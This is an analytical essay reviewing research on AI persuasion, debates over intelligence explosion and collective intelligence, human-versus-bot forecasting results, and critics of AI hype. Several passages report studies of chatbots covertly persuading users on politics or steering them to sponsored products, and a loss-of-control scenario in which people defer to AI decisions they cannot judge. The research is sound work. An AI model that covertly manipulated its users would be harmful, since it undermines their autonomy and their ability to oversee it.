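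Other studies disagree on how much personal data helps persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another that found only small effects. A voter experiment by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025, cannot isolate the effect of tailoring because its chatbot also stuck to facts. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* reports that support moved by nearly four points on a 100-point scale after about six minutes.

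A model may be able to persuade someone without working out what they are thinking. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) compared human persuaders with OpenAI's o3 model, sometimes revealing the target's state of mind to the persuader and sometimes hiding it. It concludes that models can persuade without planning around that state of mind. This weakens Rosenberg's explanation of the danger but not his belief that the danger exists.

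### Against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did, and by 8.2 points more than members of the public. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as AI's.

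The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. In the first experiment, the AI had sent 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters sent 54 words after about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Its advantage therefore came from how much it could write and how fast, but the researchers changed both at once, so the effects of length and speed cannot be separated.

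This result weakens the case for Rosenberg's greatest fear, talking assistants. Speaking 294 words takes about two minutes at 150 words a minute, and human debaters speak several times faster than the ones in this study typed. The gap might well be smaller in speech, unless tone of voice or emotional cues offset this.

AI's advantage extended from opinions to donations in the last experiment of the series, where it was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give to Save the Children. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people chose among five books. Random choice would have led 20 per cent of them to a sponsored book, but between 22 and 61 per cent chose one, depending on how they encountered the sponsored books.

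### Persuasion outside the laboratory

People in most of these experiments were paid to take part and discussed a subject that a researcher had chosen. Lin's participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real politics. Effects also fade. When Hackenburg's team contacted participants again a month after their conversations with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original change remained, which is a lot for a nine-minute chat.

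For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with web search and voice, and paid 3,160 registered American voters to use it. Participants' trust in the chatbot grew slightly over the first four weeks. It then began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, raising the subject only when it fitted naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no vote, these would be shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points.

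The chatbot had few opportunities to make its passing remarks. After five weeks, only a third of its targets had come across the subject. Even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics of conversation, 40 per cent never did. But lack of opportunity does not fully explain the small effect. If the entire effect came from the 60 per cent who did come across the subject, it would still be only about 0.06 standard deviations among them, so the remarks had little effect even on people who saw them.

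This is the best evidence against the fear that a familiar assistant will quietly reshape its users' politics. It is weaker evidence about shopping, where the customer raises the subject. The chatbot also followed fixed instructions and did not learn from each user's reactions, so it lacked the feedback loop that Rosenberg describes. Glasses that can recognise a shop window would have many more opportunities to influence the wearer, but he has not yet shown that their remarks would be more persuasive.

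### Reading emotion from faces

In 2023 Rosenberg wrote that AI can already detect facial expressions too subtle for human observers, as well as changes in blood flow and pupil size. In a later essay for VentureBeat he was more cautious, writing only that AI will probably soon read emotions better than any human. The earlier paper cites research on detecting these signals, but no experiment in which a system that watched people's faces persuaded them better than one that did not. The experiments by Hackenburg's teams all used text, so they don't provide that evidence either.

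The signals probably reveal less than he supposes. A camera can record a smile, but people smile from pleasure, politeness or embarrassment, and an angry person may keep a still face. Engineers train emotion-recognition systems on examples labelled with the supposedly correct emotion, but the label is often what an actor was pretending to feel or what an onlooker guessed. A high score against such labels may mean only that the system reproduces people's guesses.

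Rosenberg could reply that a system can respond to a feeling without understanding it. If customers who glance away at a certain moment seldom buy, the system can learn to change the subject at that moment without identifying what they feel. This reply is sound, though limited, and it makes his claim testable. The same model could argue the same case to two groups, with the camera on for only one.

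### Uneven abilities and human power

Even a large advantage in persuasion or reading speed is limited to particular tasks. Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026), who include Hinton, describe AI as displacing humans from the top of the scale of intelligence, but they avoid claiming broad "cognitive superiority" for current systems and refer instead to strong performance at tasks under specified conditions. In his New York talk, Hinton made a broader prediction, saying there is nothing about people "that the AIs won't get in the end". He expected AI to overtake the best mathematicians within a decade, which soon looked cautious after that autumn's mathematical results. But a machine can check its own work in mathematics, so success there does not guarantee equal progress at running a school or calming a frightened patient.

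People also have powers that do not depend on intelligence. They have bodies, they own the buildings and power supplies that computers need, and their signatures have legal force. Courts and committees can take a week over a decision and ask for a second opinion, which reduces the advantage of an AI adviser that can answer in a second. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* records a related objection, that people have not generally lost power by owning software that far outperforms them at some task.

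The same page quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who imagines an eight-year-old inheriting a trillion-dollar company. The child has full legal authority over it and must hire an adult to run it, but cannot tell from interviews or references which candidate is honest. If AI becomes much better than people at making decisions, people's legal power may give them as little control as the child has, because they will approve decisions they cannot judge.

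In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people made decisions in a fictional setting they knew nothing about. The results suggest that people defer to an AI assistant more readily than to an expert, even when the assistant has no information about them. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI relied on it more than the others did, although they didn't trust it more.

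## Collective intelligence as an answer to superhuman AI

A machine that can outthink any one person might still be outmatched by people working together. François Chollet, the software engineer who created Keras, a tool for building neural networks, finds this reassuring because he thinks a lone machine could never get far ahead of a whole civilisation. Louis Rosenberg thinks individuals will fall behind AI, and that people can keep up only by learning to think together in large connected groups.

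### Intelligence as the work of a civilisation

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which engineers build an AI slightly better than people at solving problems, that AI designs a better one, and the cycle repeats until AI far surpasses human intelligence. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (November 2017), Chollet argued that people who expect this misunderstand intelligence, because a brain solves problems only as part of a system that also includes a body, an upbringing, other people and their culture. Someone born 10,000 years ago with exceptional gifts would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. He thought modern people do better mainly because they have inherited books, mathematics and computers. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes Chollet's summary that "our environment, not our brain,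 is acting as the bottleneck" before disputing it.

In Chollet's view, no individual could build a superhuman AI, but civilisation as a whole eventually might. Like any person, such an AI could contribute to the next advance but could not produce a greater mind by itself. He added that civilisation has long been improving itself, since people use their tools to make better tools, and that progress has been steady. Whenever one part of the system speeds up, he argued, another holds it back.

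Chollet was sceptical about how fast AI would improve, but he still expected superhuman AI to come. He has since co-founded the AI company Ndea and lists the development of general intelligence among his main interests.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, answered nine days later in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He thought Chollet was relying on an unstated rule that no single agent can get much further alone on a problem civilisation has already worked hard at. Deep Blue was already a counterexample in chess. People had also refined the game of Go over many centuries, with masters training pupils and recording their games. The program AlphaGo Zero started with none of those records and, after playing against itself for three days, was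 far better than any human.

Chollet could reply that Go is unusually well suited to learning alone. The rules are complete, and a program can play millions of games inside a computer and find out at once who won, whereas someone designing a new AI system or a new drug has to wait for experiments. Yudkowsky partly accounted for such delays. He wrote that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster, progress might be only 50 times faster, because they would still need computers to run their tests. But most people would call 50 years of progress in one year an explosion, so Chollet's argument holds only if the bottlenecks are much tighter than that. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor later made bottlenecks of this kind central to *AI as Normal Technology*.

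Chollet also pointed out that people with extraordinary IQs do not take over the world. Yudkowsky thought this proved little, because human brains are all nearly the same. Even the cleverest chimpanzee never built a rocket, but that did not mean no human would walk on the Moon.

Their most technical disagreement was over whether general intelligence exists at all. Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no method of solving problems beats random guessing when one averages over every possible problem. Yudkowsky answered with a rule for predicting coin tosses. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next toss a probability of

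(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

of landing heads. After four heads and no tails, that is 5/6. The rule is no help with a fair coin, but it gradually learns the bias of any unfair one, so it works in many more situations than a rule that always predicts 73 per cent heads. A person is more general again, because a person would also notice if heads and tails strictly alternated. The theorem counts all imaginable worlds equally, including those where the past tells us nothing about the future. Ours is not like that, and in our world some minds plainly cope with more kinds of problem than others. Yudkowsky has the better of this exchange.

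Yudkowsky also cited Garry Kasparov's 1999 chess game against "the World", thousands of players who discussed their moves in an online forum under the guidance of four chess masters. Kasparov won. Yudkowsky blamed the slowness of human speech, which connects brains so poorly that a thousand of them do not think a thousand times as well as one. "Humans often just don't agglomerate very efficiently," he wrote. One game cannot establish that, particularly against the best player alive, but it is a reason to be less reassured by the size of a crowd.

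### Groups of machines

Even if Chollet is right that intelligence belongs to groups, machines can form groups too. Nick Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general fields, vastly exceeds that of any current thinking system (EA Forum, *Collective superintelligence*). Under this definition, the members can be human or artificial.

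According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, a collective intelligence is best at work that can be divided into parts, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. AI systems have an obvious advantage here because they can be copied exactly and can share what they learn. Yudkowsky made a similar point in reply to Chollet, writing that it hardly matters whether a machine is one agent or a hundred, as long as it pursues its goals coherently.

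The notes also explain why adding more people may achieve little by itself. Someone who worked ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. Groups compensate through the variety of their members' knowledge and methods. For numerical estimates, a simple formula shows exactly how much that variety helps.

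### Why a group can beat its members

Suppose several people guess a number whose true value is t. Call their guesses x₁, x₂ and so on, and the mean of the guesses m. Then

(m − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − m)².

The squared error of the group's mean equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses. This follows from splitting each person's error into two parts, xᵢ − t = (xᵢ − m) + (m − t). Squaring and averaging gives the variance of the guesses, the squared error of the mean, and a cross term, 2(m − t) times the average of (xᵢ − m). The cross term is zero because distances above and below a mean cancel out.

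Three people guess that a jar of 120 sweets holds 80, 100 and 150. Their mean guess is 110, which is off by 10, so the group's squared error is 100. The individual errors are 40, 20 and 30, and their squares average 966.7. The guesses differ from their mean by 30, 10 and 40, and the squares of those differences average 866.7. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the group's squared error of 100, which matches the formula.

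The variance is never negative, so the group's squared error can never be larger than the average of its members' squared errors. But the group can do worse than its best member. Guesses of 80, 120 and 130 also have a mean of 110, although the person who guessed 120 was exactly right. If the guesses had been 80, 90 and 100, the individual errors would have been the same sizes as in the first example, but all the guesses would have been too low. The variance would be only 66.7 and the group's squared error 900, so averaging would have barely reduced the error.

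Conversation can therefore help a group, make no difference or do harm. If the people who guessed 80, 100 and 150 talk until they all agree on 110, their average individual error falls because the variance is gone, but the group's answer is as wrong as before. If they all defer to a confident member who guessed 80, the answer is much worse. The group gains when the others change their minds because somebody has a good reason, such as having counted the layers in the jar. A method for connecting people has to spread good reasons faster than it spreads mere agreement.

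### Rosenberg's connected rooms

Rosenberg's remedy is a method called conversational swarm intelligence, or hyperchat. Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Collective Superintelligence*, start from the fact that live conversation works best among four to seven people and deteriorates quickly in larger groups. Fish manage better. Each fish in a school senses the movements of its neighbours through an organ called the lateral line, and because these neighbourhoods overlap, a change of direction quickly reaches the whole school. People cannot take part in overlapping conversations, since at a party we follow our own group and tune out the rest. In Rosenberg's system, AI agents do the overhearing:

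1. Software splits the participants into small rooms. A group of 35, for example, becomes seven rooms of five.
2. A language model in each room follows the discussion and picks out the main points, taking account of how strongly people seem to believe them.
3. It sends these points to agents in other rooms. In later versions, matching software favours points that a room has not yet considered, so a room sure that the Los Angeles Dodgers will win is likely to hear why they might lose.
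4. The receiving agent raises the point as an ordinary contribution to the conversation. People in that room can accept it, improve it or reject it, and their reactions may travel onwards.
5. Meanwhile, software estimates from each person's messages which answer they favour and how strongly. When time runs out, it combines these estimates into the group's answer.

The design addresses Yudkowsky's complaint about Kasparov's opponents. Nobody has to read thousands of messages, and a loud participant reaches only a few people directly. Good arguments can still reach everyone if the agents recognise them.

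That condition gives the software a good deal of power over which arguments it passes on, how it phrases them and how convinced each speaker sounds. In the IQ study the agents only relayed what people had said. But an operator who wanted a particular result could have them relay one side's arguments more fluently than the other's, and Rosenberg's warnings about persuasive AI agents would then apply to his own remedy.

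### Trials of the method

Unanimous AI has run the trials itself on its own Thinkscape platform, usually with Ganesh Mani of Carnegie Mellon University as a co-author.

The most striking result comes from the IQ study. Groups of about 35 paid participants had up to four minutes to answer each question from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test in which people choose the missing piece of a visual pattern. Another 35 people took the test alone and averaged 45.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 18.6 points. The connected groups averaged 80.5 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues defined the lone participants' average as an IQ of 100 and converted the groups' score in the usual way:

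100 + 15 × (80.5 − 45.7) / 18.6 = 128.

The p-value was below 0.001, so chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand trials. No individual participant scored as high as the average group. But the score of 100 is based on 35 people recruited online, not the general population, so 128 measures improvement and is not a true IQ.

A simple vote accounts for about half of that improvement. The researchers repeatedly drew people at random from those who had taken the test alone, sorted them into imaginary rooms, took the most popular answer in each room and then the most popular answer across rooms. These simulated crowds scored 64.1 per cent, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The connected groups beat them by 13 points (p = 0.008), so something besides voting helped, though it may just have been conversation. The study had no control group that talked in small rooms without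 agents linking them, so it cannot show that the links had any effect.

Visual puzzles also suit group discussion. Once one person sees the pattern, the others can check it for themselves, so a correct answer should spread easily. People can't check their answers this way for much of what they need to decide about the future.

Estimation and forecasting are harder tests in that respect. In *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study* (Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann, 2023), 241 connected people estimated the number of gumballs in a jar from a photograph. Their estimate was within 12 per cent of the true number, compared with an average error of 55 per cent for individuals, 25 per cent for a survey of the crowd and 42 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4. The test used only one jar, however, so the group may have been lucky. *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked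 groupwise deliberations* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024) describes an 11-week fantasy football trial in which connected groups of 25 to 30 did better than 66 per cent of people who filled in a survey (p = 0.020). The groups beat the typical participant, but about a third of individuals did as well or better.

The baseball study has the most impressive headline result but the weakest overall result. *Conversational Collective Intelligence (CCI) using Hyperchat AI in a Real-world Forecasting Task* (Schumann, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how groups of 20 to 25 fans, in five rooms, predicted the winners of 59 major-league games in the summer of 2025 after five-minute discussions. The researchers classed a forecast as high-confidence when the group expected a team to win by at least 1.5 runs. Of the 27 high-confidence forecasts, 78 per cent were right (95 per cent confidence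 interval 59 to 89 per cent), compared with the 57 per cent implied by the betting odds (p = 0.020).

The other 32 forecasts were right only 41 per cent of the time, against the 53 per cent implied by the odds. Across all 59 forecasts, the groups were right about 58 per cent of the time, against an implied 55 or so. With so few games, luck could easily produce a difference of three points. Schumann and colleagues suggest that the weak forecasts are useful too, because a gambler could bet against them. That may be true, but a group that does worse than the odds whenever it is unsure has not obviously become more intelligent. The paper also reports 88 per cent accuracy for the 16 high-confidence forecasts with the most active discussion, but the more ways researchers divide 59 games, the more likely they are to find a subset that went well by chance.

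*Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups* (Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner test, because its main result covers every game in the study. Over 12 weeks, groups of 25 to 30 basketball fans forecast 50 professional games "against the spread", a handicap that bookmakers give the stronger team so that either side of the bet should win about half the time. The groups were right in 31 of the 50 games (62 per cent, p = 0.059). Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about once in 17 attempts. Accuracy rises to 68 per cent (p = 0.017) without the 12 games that had the slowest conversations, but leaving them out again means choosing part of the results. The evidence is encouraging, and a second season with the same rules would make it much stronger or weaker.

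### Connected people against AI forecasters

Rosenberg's remedy works only if connected people can keep up with the best AI, which is a much higher standard than beating the average fan. Of these trials, only the gumball test included an AI competitor, GPT-4, which has long been out of date. The forecasting platform Metaculus offers a better comparison because it regularly tests professional forecasters against AI bots.

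In its tournament of January to April 2026, ten professionals and 173 bots forecast real events, such as the average price of American petrol in April. They had 99 scored questions in common. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions and combined their forecasts into one, usually by taking the median, and did the same with the professionals'. For a yes-or-no question on which the answer turned out to be yes, the bots' score was

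100 × ln(bots' probability of yes / professionals' probability of yes).

A negative score therefore means that the professionals did better. A score of −20, for example, might mean that the bots gave the event a 49 per cent chance and the professionals gave it 60. The professionals had three days for each question and were a connected group, able to see and comment on one another's forecasts. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts.

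| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | 95% interval −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | 95% interval −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | 95% interval −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | 95% interval −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 95% interval −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 |

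The last row comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). In the summer of 2026, a connected group of very good human forecasters could still match the best bots, but it had lost nearly all of the large lead it held a year earlier. The results do not prove that the two sides are equal, since samples of this size could hide a real difference of a few points either way. Individual forecasters also lost ground to the bots, with nine of the ten professionals beating every bot in the spring but only four in the summer.

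We also don't know how much the professionals gained from being connected. Metaculus selected them for their excellent records and had no second team of professionals working in isolation, so they might have done nearly as well without communicating. They used an ordinary comment section, so we can't infer from their success whether Rosenberg's linked rooms would serve them better.

Other comparisons between people and AI support the same conclusion but are less useful here. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems were probably level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024, while the AI systems had kept improving. The institute acknowledges this limitation and planned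 a new round with superforecasters for the autumn. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reported that a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, on 20 August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

The bots also offer a small test of Bostrom's idea that machines can think in groups. Metaculus found that in the spring tournament the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2 and larger teams did worse. By the summer the ten best bots together scored −0.26, but all 274 together scored −12.08. The formula for group error suggests why, although it applies exactly only to means. Weak bots add large errors, and they help only if those errors differ enough from everyone else's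 to cancel out. In groups of machines, as in groups of people, good members and good organisation matter more than size.

### Teams of people and AI

People competing against AI can use AI themselves. Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, gave small groups an AI agent called Scout. It followed the discussion, detected when a fact was missing, searched the internet and offered what it found, citing the source. Groups of four or five baseball fans discussed 34 games, and half of the groups had the agent for each question. The researchers switched it between groups after every question so that a group full of experts would not skew the comparison.

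Scout seems to have helped a lot with predicting winners. Excluding forecasts too close to call, rooms with the agent picked the winner 76.4 per cent of the time and rooms without it 60.0 per cent (p = 0.050). On a more sensitive measure that also counted the expected margin, error was 25 per cent lower with the agent (p = 0.006). But several rooms discussed the same game, so the 58 forecasts in each condition covered only about 17 games. When predicting whether the two teams together would score more or fewer runs than the bookmakers expected, rooms with the agent were right 41.2 per cent of the time and rooms without it 44.9 per cent. Across both types of question, rooms with the agent were right 59.4 per cent of the time and rooms without it 52.9 per cent, a gap that could well be luck.

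Schumann and colleagues think that the agent helps only when people already know something about the task, and that these fans were mostly guessing about total runs. The hypothesis is reasonable, but they formed it after seeing the results. Seventy-seven per cent of the participants thought their groups had forecast better with Scout.

The trial shows that an AI assistant can improve the forecasts of a group of fans, but not that the fans can improve the AI's. To show that, the researchers would have needed to let Scout, or a leading forecasting bot, predict the same games alone. If it had picked 76 per cent of the winners, the people would have added nothing to the accuracy of the forecasts. If it had picked 60 per cent, Rosenberg would have strong evidence that people and machines forecast better together than either does alone. The comparison would take little extra work, since the games,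 the agent and the scoring system are already in place. It would have to be repeated as models improve, because a group that improves the forecasts of one year's AI may only slow down the next year's.

However, there are reasons besides accuracy to involve people in a decision. When the residents of a town discuss whether to build a school or a swimming pool, an AI may be better than they are at predicting costs and attendance, but it can't decide for them which one they want. A method that lets thousands of them discuss the choice could be valuable even if every forecast came from a machine.

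## The critics' answer that doubt and resistance are not denial

Rosenberg's warning and remedy both assume that AI will soon be everywhere and that people must adapt to it. Emily Bender rejects this assumption. In January 2026 she replied to him and to Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who had complained on a podcast that critics call AI a scam and so take no part in deciding how to limit its damage. She thinks both men shut out anyone who doubts that "AI" is a single thing, that it is inevitable, that it has "promise" and that it will bring unlimited productivity. She writes that people who reject these premises are fighting a commercial and political project, as when residents campaign against a data centre or a union resists the devaluing of its members' work, and that they are neither frightened nor badly informed.

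Mollick had also asked critics to try AI on the hardest tasks they could find before rejecting it. Bender replies, "No, thank you," because it is not her job to test products for the companies that sell them. Critics can reasonably refuse if their complaint is about wages or pollution, but a claim that AI doesn't work has to be based on someone's experience of using it.

Most of what Bender writes is about the harm done in making and using AI. Her encyclopedia article on AI cites an estimate that about 80 per cent of the effort in making a machine-learning product is data work, such as labelling examples, which usually pays very little. After ChatGPT appeared, translators lost work and were offered jobs correcting machine translations instead, which paid less but did not take correspondingly less effort. In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister announced that a chatbot called Diella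 would count as a cabinet minister and decide public tenders. Bender thinks such decisions almost certainly need judgement, and that the politicians responsible for them are shirking it. These complaints would still apply if AI were highly capable, since nobody could hold Diella to account however well it performed.

Bender's position hardened during 2026. In August she urged readers to leave an "untenable, uncomfortable middle ground" for firm resistance (Bender, 2026). The November episode of her podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), covered American voters' rejection of data centres and the leading Democrats who were courting the industry anyway. Cohen's implicatory denial, in which someone accepts a disturbing fact and carries on as before, poorly describes a person who campaigns this hard.

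### The objection to diagnosing opponents

In his Mind Matters reply, the lawyer Richard Stevens objects mainly to a change of meaning in Rosenberg's essay. Rosenberg accuses people of denialism and then describes the denial of a grieving person, which makes a difference of opinion look like a symptom. Stevens calls this "poisoning the well", which means turning an audience against people before it hears their argument. He also fears that the two camps will stop working together on matters such as criminal uses of AI.

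Stevens would accept the word "denialism" for someone who said that AI does not exist, that nobody uses language models, or that AI systems never improve. He is right about the change of meaning, but his standard for denial is too strict. Hardly anyone makes claims that sweeping, and a person can deny a single well-documented event, as the Bluesky users came close to doing when they called the attack on Hugging Face a marketing stunt. Stevens also has a stake in the question. His institute asks readers for donations in the name of "human exceptionalism", which is close to the belief that Turing thought made people hope machines could not think. Rosenberg has a stake too, because he owns an AI company, but neither man's interest refutes his argument.

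Doubters can also explain their opponents' views psychologically. Replying to Mounk, deBoer suggests in *The Rage of the AI Guy* that consciousness makes people feel they live in a special time, and that AI makes the temptation to think so irresistible to many. That may be so, but people in 1800 who felt they lived in extraordinary times were correct. In *why smart people make weak arguments*, May suspects that some intellectuals oppose AI partly to show moral seriousness, but rightly adds that this does not refute them.

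### The stochastic parrot argument

In the 2021 paper that introduced the phrase, Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell asked whether language models could become too big. In lecture slides, Bender (2025) lists the risks the paper raised: environmental damage, costs that shut out poorer researchers, badly documented training data full of dominant and prejudiced views, and machine-made text that reinforces oppression or misleads people. The paper uses the parrot metaphor to explain the last of these risks.

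The argument starts by distinguishing form, the words on the page, from meaning, what somebody wants to convey with them. Training text contains only form, so a model can only string words into likely sequences "without any reference to meaning", according to the paper's definition, which Hidde quotes in *artificial nor intelligent*. The reader supplies the meaning. Bender explains that we make sense of a sentence by asking what its author must have been trying to tell us, which means imagining a mind behind it, and that we do this by reflex even when no mind is there. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum saw this happen with ELIZA, a chatbot he described in 1966. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by simple rules, turning "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" His secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

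This is a good argument against inferring understanding from fluent prose, but a much weaker one against inferring it from a correct answer to a new problem. A reader's imagination can make ELIZA seem sympathetic, but it doesn't affect whether a program runs or whether a proof passes software that checks every logical step.

Some of the paper's premises are also dated. In October 2026 the artist and critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, sympathetically examined its central passage sentence by sentence. The paper denies that a model's text rests on an intention to communicate, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind. Salvaggio defends the first denial by remarking that a dog can go to church but cannot be Catholic. On the second, he thinks that looking up whether a train has left makes a model more useful but doesn't give its words any more meaning, since the timetable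 is just more text. He finds the third the hardest to accept, because companies train their models on people's ratings and so fit the text to an imagined reader.

Mounk answers the parrot argument by saying that results change the world however a machine produces them. A defender of the argument can reply that the method affects when the results will fail. Bender gives the example "The police denied the protestors a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" probably means the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it probably means the protesters. A translator into French has to know which, because *la police* is feminine and singular and so takes a different pronoun from the protesters. Word patterns will often yield the right pronoun, but Bender argues that getting it right in general takes an understanding of the text and of society. Two systems might therefore do equally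 well on familiar sentences even though only one of them can handle unfamiliar ones.

That reply is sound, and it turns the parrot comparison into a prediction about how a system will handle unusual cases. If the system keeps getting them right, knowing that it "only" uses patterns becomes less and less helpful in deciding whether to rely on it.

Ray and Guest (2026) offer another defence in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*. They think it is a mistake either to dismiss language models as parrots or to soften the criticism each time the models improve, because what matters is "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost". A student who hands in a faultless essay written by a chatbot has not learned to write. Mounk's reply fails here because the purpose of the essay was to teach the student, but it succeeds when an employer needs only a finished report.

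The critics' case is weakest where it relies on names. Transformer quotes Bender's suggestion that people replace "AI" with "SALAMI", short for Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences, and then ask whether the SALAMI understands. The question sounds ridiculous, but so does asking whether a kilo and a half of fatty tissue understands, and brains do understand. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* similarly criticises the description "word guessing", which sounds expert and seems to rebut claims about AI's impact without addressing them. *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) makes the better recommendation of describing a system by what people build it or use it to do, which is easier to check.

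### Marcus's case against relying on language models

Gary Marcus accepts the aim of building intelligent machines. His December 2024 reply to Newton, *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, complains that Newton wrongly credited him with the view that superintelligence may never come and that language models will fade as digital collectibles did. Marcus says that artificial general intelligence will come, but not soon, and that it will need new ideas and hybrid systems in which a language model is one tool among many. He accuses Newton of confusing AI in general with generative AI, which produces text and images. AlphaFold 3, for example, predicts the structures of proteins by combining generative AI with older methods, so its success is poor evidence that more data and computing power will turn a chatbot into a general intelligence.

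His main technical point is that fixing an example does not necessarily fix the class of errors it belongs to. In 2020 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis reported that GPT-3 had trouble reasoning about causes, physical objects, other people's minds and mathematics. Newer models could answer the published examples, which were presumably in their training data, but Marcus held that all four weaknesses remained.

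A hypothetical example shows how Newton and Marcus could both be right. A critic publishes 20 puzzles about pouring liquids, all of which a model gets wrong. The next model solves all 20. Researchers then write 200 fresh puzzles of the same kind, and the old model solves 30 of them while the new one solves 120. Newton can point to the rise from 15 to 60 per cent, and Marcus to the 80 puzzles the new model still gets wrong. The original 20 made the old model look worse than it was, because critics publish failures. They also made the new model look better than it was, so only the fresh puzzles would help a hospital decide whether to rely on it.

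Marcus also rejects the choice in Newton's essay between AI that is fake and AI that is dangerous. He argues that a system with no grasp of facts is very useful to propagandists, and that one that makes things up could still end up choosing targets for weapons. He would bet heavily that language models were reaching diminishing returns, but he writes, "I wouldn't bet the entire species on it." He considers even a 5 per cent chance of being wrong reason to start at once on regulation and a global treaty, which might take a decade. Newton had asked sceptics to plan for the possibility that scaling keeps working, and Marcus, the sceptic he criticised most, was already doing so.

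Mathematics has held up worst of the four weaknesses. Marcus could answer that a language model joined to a proof checker is the kind of hybrid he was asking for, but that defence would not cover proofs that a model writes unaided.

### Riley's groups of sceptics

Benjamin Riley sorts AI sceptics into eight groups, and only the neo-Luddites came close to thinking AI is fake. In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, he points out that if AI were fake, teachers would not need to worry about students using it to avoid thinking. When he pressed Newton to name sceptics other than Marcus, Newton named only Ed Zitron and the website Pivot to AI, both of which Riley classes as neo-Luddites.

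The groups differ more sharply on whether their case would weaken if AI became much better, a question Riley does not ask. The last column of the table gives their likely answers.

| Group | Main objection | Would much better AI weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive scientists | Language models reason and generalise poorly | Yes |
| Neuroscientists and linguists | Fluent language is not understanding | Partly |
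| Critics of AI art and literature | Art expresses a human life | No |
| Critics of AI in education | Companies oversell it, and students stop making an effort | Only the first half |
| Gebru, Bender and others around the research institute DAIR | Technology serves oppression and powerful companies | No |
| Neo-Luddites | The business model is bad, and so is the effect on workers | Only the first half |
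| The "Princeton school" | Some uses do harm, but fears of catastrophe are overblown | Yes, as to catastrophe |
| Technical sceptics | Systems have limits and odd failures that people should understand | Partly |
| Marcus | Several of the above | Partly |

The list shows that a new benchmark result could undermine one kind of scepticism without affecting another, though it cannot show how common each view is among the public.

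### The Fields medallists' declaration

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, often called the Nobel Prize of mathematics, issued a declaration that severely criticised AI in mathematics while fully accepting its capability. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the declaration came a week after AI had solved one of the subject's biggest open problems. One of the winners, Terence Tao, published the text on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). It opens by admitting that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics".

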